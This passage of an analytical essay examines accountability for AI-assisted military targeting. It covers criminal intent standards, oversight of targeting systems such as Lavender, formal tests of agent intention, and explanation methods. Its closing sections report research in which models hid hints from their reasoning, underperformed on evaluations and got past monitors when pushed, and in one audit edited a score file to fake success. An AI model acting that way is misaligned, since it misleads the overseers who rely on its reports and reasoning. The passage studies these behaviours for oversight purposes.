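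Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that the comparison is empirical, and that a state wanting to use an autonomous weapon must show, for each kind of combat, that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks machines may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He cites statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, but these measure whether soldiers hit what they aim at, and the more serious targeting error is aiming at the wrong thing. The figures he cites on misidentification in Afghanistan and Iraq are more relevant.

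Heller also argues that automation bias is harmful only when the machine's recommendations are wrong, and that the problem otherwise is the person who overrules them. That is true, but an officer can't tell in advance which recommendations are wrong. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, about 100 of every 10,000 recommendations would be wrong. Officers who checked carefully might catch some of these but also reject some correct ones. Heller would say that only evidence can settle whether the checking helps on balance, and somebody has to collect it.

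His own test therefore requires a good deal of monitoring. A state can't show that its software does as well as soldiers unless it keeps records of both, and others have little reason to believe the result unless an outsider can examine those records. His argument does refute the case for banning AI merely because it's opaque, since armies accept opaque humans. Bo's reply suggests applying the same standard to both by asking for better evidence about human decisions too. Even with an excellent error rate, nobody could tell from it whether a particular officer had used a correct recommendation as an excuse.

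### Who has to be able to check

Being accountable for a decision means answering for it to someone who can check whether the answer is true. A military's own lawyers can do some of this checking. One argument for outside oversight is that each insider sees only a small part of the process and can honestly blame the rest. In a description by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan that Bo quotes, the person who estimated the casualties feels that the commander pushed for an unrealistic figure. The commander believes that he acted on good information and stayed within his limits, and everyone can blame the mistake on poor intelligence.

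People can wrongly blame the software for a decision, but investigators may also be too quick to blame the nearest human. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which people kept holding pilots responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An outsider who could follow the whole process would be more likely to avoid both mistakes.

Giving outsiders this access may also help the enemy. Suppose an explanation reveals that a model recognises missile launchers by their length and the spacing of their wheels. An enemy who obtained it could build a frame around each launcher so that it looked like a bus, or make real buses look like launchers, wait for the strike and film the result. A single leak would be enough, and every additional reader makes one more likely. An army might reasonably decide never to produce such an explanation, so that there is nothing to steal. It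 might also fear that a model simple enough to explain would be less accurate, and so could harm more civilians.

Still, an enemy can already learn some of this by parking decoys in the open and watching which ones get bombed. An inspector general can study a classified explanation in a secure room after the operation, without sharing it, just as she could study the order for a fake brigade. Much of what she needs, such as a record that an officer opened an image at 14:02 and approved the strike at 14:03, wouldn't help an enemy hide a launcher.

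The danger of helping the enemy is a strong reason not to publish explanations or give them to rival states, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a few cleared overseers. The fourth premise therefore still holds if "outside" can mean outside the deciding unit. The public would then have to trust what those overseers report. Courts face a harder problem, because a defendant should normally see the evidence against him. Corn asks whether a court should ever count it against a defendant when someone resists handing over evidence about an attack decision. If it did, a commander could suffer for secrets that his government had good reason to keep.

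### What armies should be allowed to field

The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons, wants a stricter rule than the fifth item on the list. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a legal requirement of "explicability" for autonomous weapons, which would prohibit some kinds of system. The group notes that civilian law already imposes such duties, including towards people harmed by automated data processing.

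Monitorability in principle is a weaker requirement. A neural network that nobody can explain could meet it, and the rule would mainly exclude vague purposes such as "supports force protection".

A rule this modest can't make the use of force accountable by itself. An army could obey it and still withhold its records, so overseers would also need a right of access. The legal premises also depend on what the approving officer saw and believed, which the working definition of monitorability leaves out. That definition covers only whether a use kept to its purpose, so a rule based on the legal premises would have to require evidence of both.

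The most serious objection to any such rule is that checking takes time. Suppose a launcher comes out of a tunnel and will fire at a city in ten minutes. If the check takes twelve, people in that city die. Some tasks, such as stopping an incoming missile, may leave no time for a person to decide. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for an "AI-first" force, reflects the fear that a more careful military will lose to a faster one. A rival who skips the check can shoot first, and since neither side can see whether the other is being careful, each has a reason to skip it even if both would be better off checking. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want more regulation, acknowledge that governments may refuse to regulate alone for fear of losing an advantage.

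But most of what monitorability requires happens before or after those ten minutes. A command writes down the purpose before the operation, and the inspector reads the record weeks later. Software can store the images and clicks while the officer works. Even an air-defence system that fires within seconds can keep its radar data.

The delays come from a second person's review before the shot and from testing before a new model enters service. Planned air strikes usually leave time for the second review, but testing is the harder problem. If suppliers release a better model every few months and a force spends half a year testing each one, its troops will always use old software. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for a new review after "substantial" updates, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that it doesn't define the term. A force in a hurry could therefore skip most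 of these reviews. The need for speed is thus a serious argument against long approvals and against reviews in the middle of a fight, but a weak one against keeping records.

Speed does affect what the records can show. Bo cites a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as targets. One source told the magazine that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the person was male. A perfect record of those 20 seconds would show that the officer knew almost nothing about the target. Somebody had already made the more important decision, that 20 seconds was enough.

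## Whose intent an overseer is looking for

The person who decided that 20 seconds was enough was probably not the officer who spent them. An investigator who questions only that officer can learn what he had in mind when he clicked, but not why his superiors expected so little checking. At least four people or groups behind an AI-assisted strike can have intentions of their own, and some researchers would add the software:

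- The state adopts the system, pays for it and decides what kind of war to use it in.
- The commander sets limits, such as how confident the software must be before it marks a target and how many civilian deaths officers may accept.
- The operator approves or rejects a particular recommendation.
- The developer chooses what the software learns to find and which mistakes it learns to avoid.
- The system ranks one option above another, though researchers dispute whether it can intend anything by doing so.

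These intentions may differ. A government may buy the software to shorten a war, while the commander loosens the limits because his air force is running out of targets, and the operator approves whatever the software recommends because his shift is about to end. The evidence for each is also kept in different places, from cabinet papers to a settings file, so an overseer has to decide whose intent matters before she knows what to ask for. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, uses "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding one responsible person among so many contributors.

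### What criminal law counts as intent

Under Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge, unless the definition of the crime sets its own mental standard. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) describes two ways a person can intend a consequence under this article. He may mean to cause it, which lawyers call direct intent, or he may be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", even if he would rather it didn't. Someone who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on it intends the passengers' deaths in this weaker sense.

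Direct intent doesn't require a person to expect success. A sniper who fires at a nurse from two kilometres away, expecting to miss, still means to kill her. A minority of scholars think Article 30 also requires the sniper to expect a hit, because it joins intent and knowledge with "and".

If the accused didn't want the result, the court requires that he was very sure it would happen. In 2007, judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga held that it was enough to know of a risk and accept it. In 2009 another chamber rejected this in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba and required "virtual certainty", and the court has since kept to that standard.

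In law, a person is reckless if they foresee a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. Whether recklessness is enough for a conviction depends on the court. According to Coco, it generally isn't enough under the International Criminal Court's default rule. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians, and the Red Cross commentary on the 1977 protocol that defines this crime takes the same view. Negligence, where the person never thought of the risk, is generally not enough for a war crime conviction.

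Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before. Under pressure for results, he dismisses the warnings and lets it operate in a city, where it mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. The general could be guilty under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, but under Article 30 a prosecutor would need to show that he was virtually certain of such a result, and a few earlier mistakes elsewhere probably wouldn't prove that.

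AI makes certainty harder to prove. Software that learns from data can behave in ways that its programmers can't predict precisely, so its users form expectations by watching it work. Greipl imagines a soldier who sends such a weapon to kill a wounded enemy, which is a war crime, but the weapon kills a different wounded man. The soldier wanted to commit this kind of crime, but he didn't foresee this death, and the mismatch is evidence that he couldn't tell what the weapon would do. If it had killed the man he chose, nobody would have noticed that he understood the weapon just as poorly.

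This difficulty probably matters less for decision-support systems. An officer who approves a strike on a marked building knows fairly well where the missile will land, but he may not know what the building is. Article 30 treats that as a circumstance of the crime rather than a consequence, and a person knows a circumstance if he is aware that it exists. So with software like Maven, lawyers will mostly argue about whether the officer knew the building was a school, and seldom about whether he knew what the missile would do to it.

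*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that the people in charge of them would answer for the results much as commanders answer for their troops. This approach is attractive because a commander can sometimes be guilty if he should have known of his subordinates' crimes, even if he didn't. The paper also proposes using the idea of "digital co-perpetrators" to cover people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

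But software, unlike a soldier who commits a crime, has no guilty mind for the commander to answer for. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers among the commanders, although a procurement officer can't call off a strike. Coco takes a simpler approach, treating a person who uses AI to commit a crime as the direct perpetrator, as if he had pulled a trigger. Under this approach, anyone who knowingly made an essential contribution to a shared plan is guilty alongside him. That includes an analyst who agrees to hide a system's false alarms so that the general can keep using it, but not one who hides them to protect his bonus without knowing what the general is planning. Other rules, such as those on assisting a crime, might cover the second analyst.

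Other scholars have suggested strict liability, under which a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove any state of mind. But a court would then treat an honest mistake and a massacre alike, at least until sentencing. None of these proposals is current law at the International Criminal Court. An inspector general doesn't need them, because she can find that an officer failed to take feasible precautions without proving recklessness or intent.

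### One approval in three states of mind

Suppose software labels a school as a barracks, and an officer approves a strike on it on a weekday morning. We can imagine three versions of this officer. The mistaken officer believes the label. The indifferent officer suspects that the building is a school and doesn't care. The murderous officer knows that it is a school and wants to hit it.

All three officers click the same button at the same time, and the missile kills the same children. The mistaken officer has committed no war crime, though he may have been careless. The murderous officer is guilty under either court's standard. The indifferent officer's guilt depends on which court tries him, because his suspicion falls well short of the awareness that Article 30 requires but might meet the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard.

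The three officers differ in what would have changed their minds. If a colleague had told the mistaken officer that the building was a school, he would have cancelled the strike. The indifferent officer would have gone ahead even if he had been told that it was a school, or that the pupils were on holiday. The murderous officer would have delayed the strike until the pupils returned if he had been told they were on holiday.

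Usually nobody asked the officer these questions, so an investigator has to look for occasions when he faced something similar. For example, an analyst may have messaged him to ask whether the marks in the yard were a football pitch, and he replied "just clear it". Or he may have learned that the building emptied at noon and then moved the strike from the afternoon to the morning. The morning timing alone would be weak evidence, because soldiers are also in their barracks on Tuesday mornings.

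The mistaken officer and the indifferent one are the hardest to tell apart. Both may have left the satellite image unopened, one because he trusted the software and the other because he preferred not to know. A stored record of an officer's past decisions might help. If it shows that he opened the image for 40 other targets that week, he needs to explain why he didn't open this one. If nobody in his unit ever opened the images, the omission reveals almost nothing about him, and the investigator should ask the commander about it.

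The murderous officer benefits from the software's mistake. Without the software, he would have had to persuade an analyst to call the school a barracks, and the analyst might testify later. With it, he only has to leave the false label uncorrected. His screen shows the same things the mistaken officer would have seen, so the evidence against him would have to come from somewhere else, such as a private message about the school, a visit there before the war, or a real barracks nearby that he chose not to attack.

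The officer's conduct afterwards would also be worth examining. An honest officer who learns what he has hit should report it and stop any further strikes that rely on the same data. But his conduct shouldn't be given too much weight, because a guilty officer can act shocked and an innocent one may panic and delete his messages.

### Intent in a setting

An operator who handles dozens of targets a day may form hardly any intent about each one. The commander who set the rules usually had more time to think, and some of that thinking is recorded as numbers. The best-known example comes from reporting on Israel's war in Gaza, though Israel disputes most of that reporting.

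The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on both Lavender and a system called the Gospel. According to Common Dreams, the Gospel generates targets that are buildings and structures rather than people. The reporter Yuval Abraham based the account of Lavender on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. UPI (2024), citing the Guardian, reports that the army used Lavender to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets.

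The army reportedly made several of the decisions before any operator saw a name. Longreads (2024) quotes Abraham's finding that the army gave "sweeping approval" early in the war for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the system had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. The army reportedly did this knowing that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, relays the claim that the army considered this rate tolerable. The army also reportedly decided in advance how many civilian deaths it would accept. Conley's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (2024) put the number at 100 for each official.

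If the error rate is right, the operator and the commander could foresee different things. An operator looking at one name faced about a 1 in 10 chance that it was wrong, which is far from virtual certainty. A commander who approved the use of the list for 100 strikes could be virtually certain that some of them would be aimed at the wrong people, though he couldn't say which. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 names are right is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Across 37,000 names, the same rate would give about 3,700 errors.

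A court probably shouldn't convict him on that arithmetic alone. Any general who orders a long campaign knows that some strikes will go wrong, and that knowledge doesn't make all such generals criminals. The crime of attacking civilians also requires making them the object of the attack, and a commander who tolerates errors may still be aiming at fighters. The case against him would be stronger if his staff had told him that a five-minute check would cut the error rate from 10 percent to 2, and he had refused it because he wanted a longer list. An investigator could tell from the number in the settings what he accepted, but would need the discussion behind it to learn why.

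A casualty limit is a ceiling on the deaths that officers expect, not on deaths caused by mistakes, and a limit of 100 doesn't show that anybody wanted 100 deaths. But proportionality depends on what each attack would achieve. Two armies' orders could contain the same limit and use it differently. If officers in one army treated every strike below the ceiling as approved, they weren't making the judgement the law requires, and whoever told them to work that way had made it for them, badly. If the other army's ceiling only marked the point where a more senior officer had to decide, it might even have restrained its officers.

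A third reported system, "Where's Daddy?", is an example of a choice made in the design. According to The Conversation, it monitored people whom Lavender had identified and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. An anonymous intelligence officer quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* said that the army bombed operatives at home "as a first option" and that the system "was built to look for them in these situations". If so, somebody chose the family home as the place of attack long before an operator received the alert. The reason could have been indifference to the families or that a man is easiest to find at home, but the alert would not show which.

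Israel rejects much of this. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it wasn't a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the IDF denying that it uses any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said information systems are only tools for analysts, who have orders to verify independently that each target is lawful. In its published response to the Guardian, the IDF said it strikes only military targets and operatives, follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, and faces an enemy that hides among civilians.

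The two accounts may be partly compatible. The army may have ordered independent checks while an officer spent only 20 seconds on each name. The important question would then be whether his commanders knew. But the accounts can't both be right about whether the army required officers to check the intelligence behind Lavender's choices. The critical sources are anonymous, and the army is defending itself. The army gave its "database" description in reply to a newspaper, after it had used the software, so the description would count as a purpose stated in advance only if an earlier document said the same.

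### What developers and governments meant

A developer expresses some of his intentions by deciding which errors matter most. Suppose he trains software to find fighters and penalizes each missed fighter five times as heavily as each civilian marked by mistake. If a person's chance of being a fighter is p, the expected penalty is 5p for leaving him unmarked and 1 − p for marking him. Marking has the lower expected penalty whenever p is above 1 in 6, so the software will learn to mark many people who are probably civilians.

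That number sounds monstrous for a list of people to bomb, but it would be sensible for an alarm at the gate of a base, where a guard walks over and looks at everyone the software marks. If the developer built the software for the gate and a commander later used it for bombing, the number doesn't show that the developer intended to kill civilians. An investigator would have to find out what use the developer knew about. She might check the contract or the test plan, or ask whether he kept supplying updates after he learned of the bombing.

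The decisive intent can even belong to the other side. In another of Coco's scenarios, a cyber specialist secretly alters the training data for an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military sites. He hopes the deaths will reduce international support for the enemy. The weapon in this scenario is autonomous, but the same trick would work on a decision-support system whose officers approved its targets in good faith. An investigator who examined only those officers would find honest mistakes and no crime, and would miss the specialist in another country who intended the deaths.

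*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes judging intent from the design itself, so that an outcome counts as intentional if someone chose the algorithm's structure because it would cause that outcome. This test would suit "Where's Daddy?", if the officer's description is accurate. It is less helpful for unplanned behaviour that emerged in training.

It isn't clear whose intent would count as a state's. A minister may approve a system to save money, and the generals may want it for something else. Overseers don't usually have to settle this, because a state is generally responsible when its forces break the law of armed conflict, whatever it intended. Genocide is the main exception, because an intent to destroy a group is part of the crime. Even without a confession, some designs would be hard to explain innocently. Greipl cites a newspaper report that the Chinese government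 combined surveillance cameras with AI to identify Uighurs by their appearance and record their movements, which no single operator could have improvised. But a state can buy a general-purpose system like Maven for almost any reason, so overseers can learn very little about its intent from the purchase.

### Whether a system can intend anything

Most international lawyers refuse to treat software as a criminal, because as far as they can tell it isn't aware of anything, and nobody knows what punishing it would involve. Computer scientists have nevertheless tried to define intention without relying on awareness. A standard textbook on systems of interacting agents calls the attempt "the road to hell", according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), and there is no consensus on how to do it.

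Legal definitions of intent are hard to apply to software. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) tries one from the legal philosopher Duff, under which a person intends an outcome if he wants it, believes that an act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Software that learns from rewards arguably wants whatever its trainers reward. It is more doubtful that it believes anything, especially if it has no internal model of what its actions lead to.

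Under a more usable definition, an agent intended an outcome if, roughly, another action would have been at least as good as the one it chose had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, a woman who waters her plants intends them to grow, because she would stay indoors if they were certain to grow without her. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) developed one version of this definition, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refined it.

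Suppose planning software compares two strikes. Strike A would destroy a launcher, worth 10 points, and block a road, worth 2. Strike B would hit something else worth 5. The software recommends strike A, by 12 points to 5.

- Guarantee that the launcher will be destroyed whichever strike the software picks. Strike B now scores 5 + 10 = 15, and strike A still scores 12. The software would switch to B, so it intended the launcher's destruction.
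- Guarantee instead that the road will be blocked. Strike B scores 5 + 2 = 7, and strike A still wins with 12. The software would not switch, so the blocked road was a side effect, though a welcome one.

If the results are uncertain, the scores are averages weighted by how likely each result is. In symbols, an agent that chose action *a* intended a set of outcomes *o* if there was an alternative *b* for which

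U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*, with *o* guaranteed)

and no smaller set of outcomes would have been enough. U is the score that the agent expects.

The condition about smaller sets allows for people who act for several reasons at once, but it also makes the answer depend on the alternatives. Suppose strike B didn't exist and the software could only choose strike A or do nothing, which scores 0. Doing nothing would score 10 with the launcher guaranteed and 2 with the road guaranteed, both less than strike A's 12. It would reach 12 only with both guaranteed. Neither outcome is enough alone, so the software now intended both, although the road is worth the same as before. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention in their sense depends on the model, and that people may disagree about which model is right, as the prosecution and defence in a war crimes trial would.

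The definition is also narrower than criminal law. Suppose strike A would certainly kill 20 people in a clinic beside the launcher, and the software gives their deaths no weight. Guaranteeing the deaths would leave the scores at 12 and 5, so the deaths count as unintended. Ward and colleagues say their definition captures only direct intent. In their example, a man who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy his neighbour's car, doesn't intend to destroy the car. Under Article 30, a commander who was virtually certain of the deaths in the clinic would have intended them as a consequence, even if he gained nothing from them. His guilt would still depend on the rest of the crime's definition, including proportionality if the launcher was his target.

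The test must also use the agent's own scores and probabilities. The mistaken officer would have chosen another target if the building were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to destroy it. The building was a school, but it doesn't follow that he intended to destroy a school, because he believed it was a barracks. An investigator who ran the test on the facts about the town, rather than on the officer's beliefs, would wrongly conclude that he did.

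Nobody can read the scores in an officer's head, and those inside learned software are hard to find too. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs only behaviour. The tester changes the situation so that the outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to earlier experiments with a simple video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the program still went to the end of the level, so it hadn't been trying to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did change its route.

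The test gave a less clear result with GPT-4, a large language model. Ward and colleagues asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make a bomb, since it refused when the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues think the extra sentence may instead have alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it put more weight on avoiding harm. An auditor of targeting software could have the same problem. If she told a model that the school on the map would be destroyed anyway, she might also be giving it new information, that the building was a school.

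The behavioural test works best on systems that reliably adapt to pursue a goal. Planning software that ranks strikes may be close enough. An auditor with a working copy could mark the launcher as already destroyed and see whether strike A stayed at the top of the list. A vision model that labels buildings doesn't adapt this way, because it gives the same picture the same score whatever happens to the building afterwards. On this definition it has no intent, though its mistakes can be just as deadly.

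Even a clear test result wouldn't establish anyone's guilt. The launcher in Strike A is a lawful target, so the software's "intention" to destroy it is not a crime. It would be alarming if the test showed that planning software ranked strikes higher because they would kill civilians, but the guilty person would be whoever arranged this or knowingly let it continue. The auditor would still have to find out who that was and what they knew.

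The test can occasionally help with a human as well. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a launcher mainly to destroy the warehouse beside it, but the launcher drives away before the strike and an analyst tells him so. If he orders the strike anyway, he clearly didn't need the launcher to be there. If he calls it off, the launcher was at least part of his reason, though he may have wanted to destroy the warehouse too and lost his excuse. Most investigators won't have this evidence, because the launcher will usually still be there when the missile arrives.

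## What an explanation of an AI output can show

If somebody stored the inputs and the exact version of the model, an investigator can often change one fact, rerun the software and see whether the output changes. She can't test an officer's decision to approve a strike this way. Engineers have other ways of explaining an output, even when nobody can understand the calculation behind it. These methods can give different explanations of the same output because they measure different things, so an overseer who receives an explanation needs to know which method produced it.

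### One nomination, explained four ways

Suppose a program gives buildings a score from 0 to 1 and nominates those above 0.70 as targets. It has two inputs, a recent satellite image of the building and the building's entry in a database. A walled building on the edge of a town, with two lorries in its yard, scores 0.90. An analyst labelled it a "military compound" in the database in 2014. The soldiers left in 2019 and a clothing factory moved in, but nobody updated the label.

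Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. An engineer runs the program on each combination of inputs and replaces whatever she leaves out with something neutral, here a blank entry or a blurred image:

| Inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Label only | 0.50 |
| Image only | 0.40 |
| Label and image | 0.90 |

The label adds 0.40 if the engineer puts it in first and 0.50 if she puts it in after the image. A widely used measure called the Shapley value averages what each input adds over the possible orders, which gives the label 0.45. The image adds 0.30 or 0.40, depending on the order, so its value is 0.35. These two values and the starting score of 0.10 add up to 0.90.

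An auditor learns from this that an old database entry accounted for much of the score, so she should find out who last checked it. She can't tell from the figures that the label was wrong, because a correct label would have had the same value. The image alone would have left the score at 0.40, but the figures might make her think that the image supported the nomination nearly as well as the label did, and that the program would have nominated the factory without the label. The values also depend on what the engineer used as a neutral replacement. Using the label "factory" instead of a blank would probably have produced different values for the same program.

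For the image itself, attribution often produces a coloured map of the areas that raised the score. The auditor could see from a bright patch over the yard where to look, but not whether the lorries, the tyre marks or the shape of the wall had raised the score.

A surrogate model is a simple program that an engineer fits to the outputs of a complicated one. Here it might be the rule "nominate any walled building with at least two lorries". Anyone can read such a rule, and an auditor could ask the commander whether he would have signed an order in those words. But the rule only approximates the program. If it agrees with the program on 95% of 1,000 nominations, it misdescribes the other 50. Inspectors mostly investigate strikes that went wrong, which often involve unusual buildings, and a simple rule tends to fit unusual buildings worst. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 buildings had changed use since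 their last database entry. The rule could misdescribe the program's output for all 20 and still agree with it 95% of the time.

The rule can mislead even when its result matches the program's. It would nominate the clothing factory, as the program did, because the factory has a wall and two lorries. But the program would have rejected the factory without the label, which isn't part of the rule. An auditor should also check the rule on buildings that the program rejected, since a rule that nominated every building would match all 1,000 of the program's nominations.

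In a counterfactual test, an auditor changes one input and runs the program again. Here the auditor deletes the old label but keeps the image, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.40. Without that label, the program would not have nominated the factory. This is probably the most useful result for an investigation, because it comes close to answering a lawyer's question of whether the mistake would have happened if somebody had kept the database up to date.

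The test can still mislead the auditor. Another agency may have copied the label onto a map that the program also reads. Deleting the original would then leave the score at 0.90, and she would wrongly conclude that the label didn't matter. If few entries in the training data were blank, the program's score for a blank entry may mean little, so she should also try the correct label, "clothing factory". A satellite may also have photographed that side of the town only because the database listed a military compound there. If so, there would have been no image to score without the label, and rerunning the program can't reveal that.

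Finally, suppose a language model reads the database entry and a description of the image, recommends the building as a target, and writes: "The site has a high perimeter wall and heavy vehicles in the yard, which is consistent with military storage." An auditor learns from this what the officer probably read before he approved the strike. She can check both facts against the image, and both are true. But the sentence doesn't mention the label. If the model stops recommending the building once she deletes the label, the written reasoning left out the main reason. A language model that wrote the same sentence to explain the scoring program's output would be even less reliable, because it would be guessing from the inputs without access to that program's calculations.

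None of these methods explains why the officer approved the strike. But an explanation on his screen makes it harder for him to claim later that he didn't know what the score was based on. If the screen showed him that half the score came from a 2014 label, he had a reason to ask how old the information was. If an engineer works out the same figure for an inquiry six months later, it is evidence of how the software produced the score, but not of what the officer knew when he approved the strike.

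### Whether models give their real reasons

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. The sentence about the wall and the lorries was accurate and plausible, but not faithful.

Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text records how the model reached its answer, researchers introduce a factor themselves, so they know what a faithful account should mention. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. This is the same counterfactual test that the auditor ran on the label.

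Chen and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so an inspector shouldn't take length as a sign of faithfulness.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for a ByteDance model to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

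Acknowledgement rates also varied by type of hint. The models acknowledged 53.9% of "sycophancy" hints, which prompt a model to agree with somebody. In a headquarters, such a hint might be a colonel's note in the file that the building is "probably a barracks". A model could adopt the colonel's view and then justify it by citing the wall and the lorries. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a model's explanations may rarely reveal that it relied on an old database label, because such labels look helpful.

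In Young's study, an inspector who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements of the hint. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Seeing the chain of thought wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal states which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

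These percentages depend partly on how researchers classify the cases. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three different methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore reflect only a difference in classification method. The questions also came from academic tests, and a model might treat an intelligence file differently.

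*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the measure, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A remark about a professor might lead a model to look at answer B again and find a good argument for it. That argument would be a real part of how the model reached its answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it. The objection is reasonable, and it means that a low rate of acknowledgement doesn't make all the rest of the reasoning fake. But an auditor investigating the clothing factory needs to know about the label, so an account that left it out would be inadequate even if the rest were faithful.

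### Monitoring the reasoning of a model

A chain of thought that leaves things out can still reveal something important, such as a plan to cheat on a task. AI researchers use the term "monitorability" to mean that a person or a program can detect such things by reading the model's reasoning. The term does not cover checking whether an army kept to its stated purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports.

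OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical report published with the model, known as the system card, as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

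OpenAI reports that the findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. On 9 September, it added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

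A military unit with something to hide could use the instructions a model receives before each task to tell it to leave certain subjects out of its reasoning, though an army wouldn't normally tell its planning software to evade inspectors. Inspectors should therefore ask for the instructions as well as the reasoning. Two experiments, which measured different properties, also suggest that overseers need to test each new model separately rather than assume that a finding about one will hold for its replacement. Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it, whereas the most faithful model in Young's experiment was the newer of the two DeepSeek models.

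If a model's text is unreliable, another possibility is to examine the numbers inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to do this. Anthropic summarised the paper in *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026).

The researchers take the list of numbers that a language model holds at one of its middle layers and calculate how a small change to it would affect the words that the model goes on to produce, either immediately or later in the text. In symbols, they compute

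J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the list at the middle layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model works out its next word. They average over 1,000 texts, so J captures what a pattern of numbers generally disposes the model to say and not its effect in one particular context. When they multiply J by the list from a new text and convert the result into word scores, they get a ranking of words that the model may never write. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J.

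To check whether these words affect the answer, the researchers ran another counterfactual test, this time inside the model. They asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the ranking, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Anthropic also used the lens in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the ranking. Anthropic interprets this as revealing the model's intentions. But it might only show that the model represented the edit as manipulation, which is closer to knowledge than to an aim.

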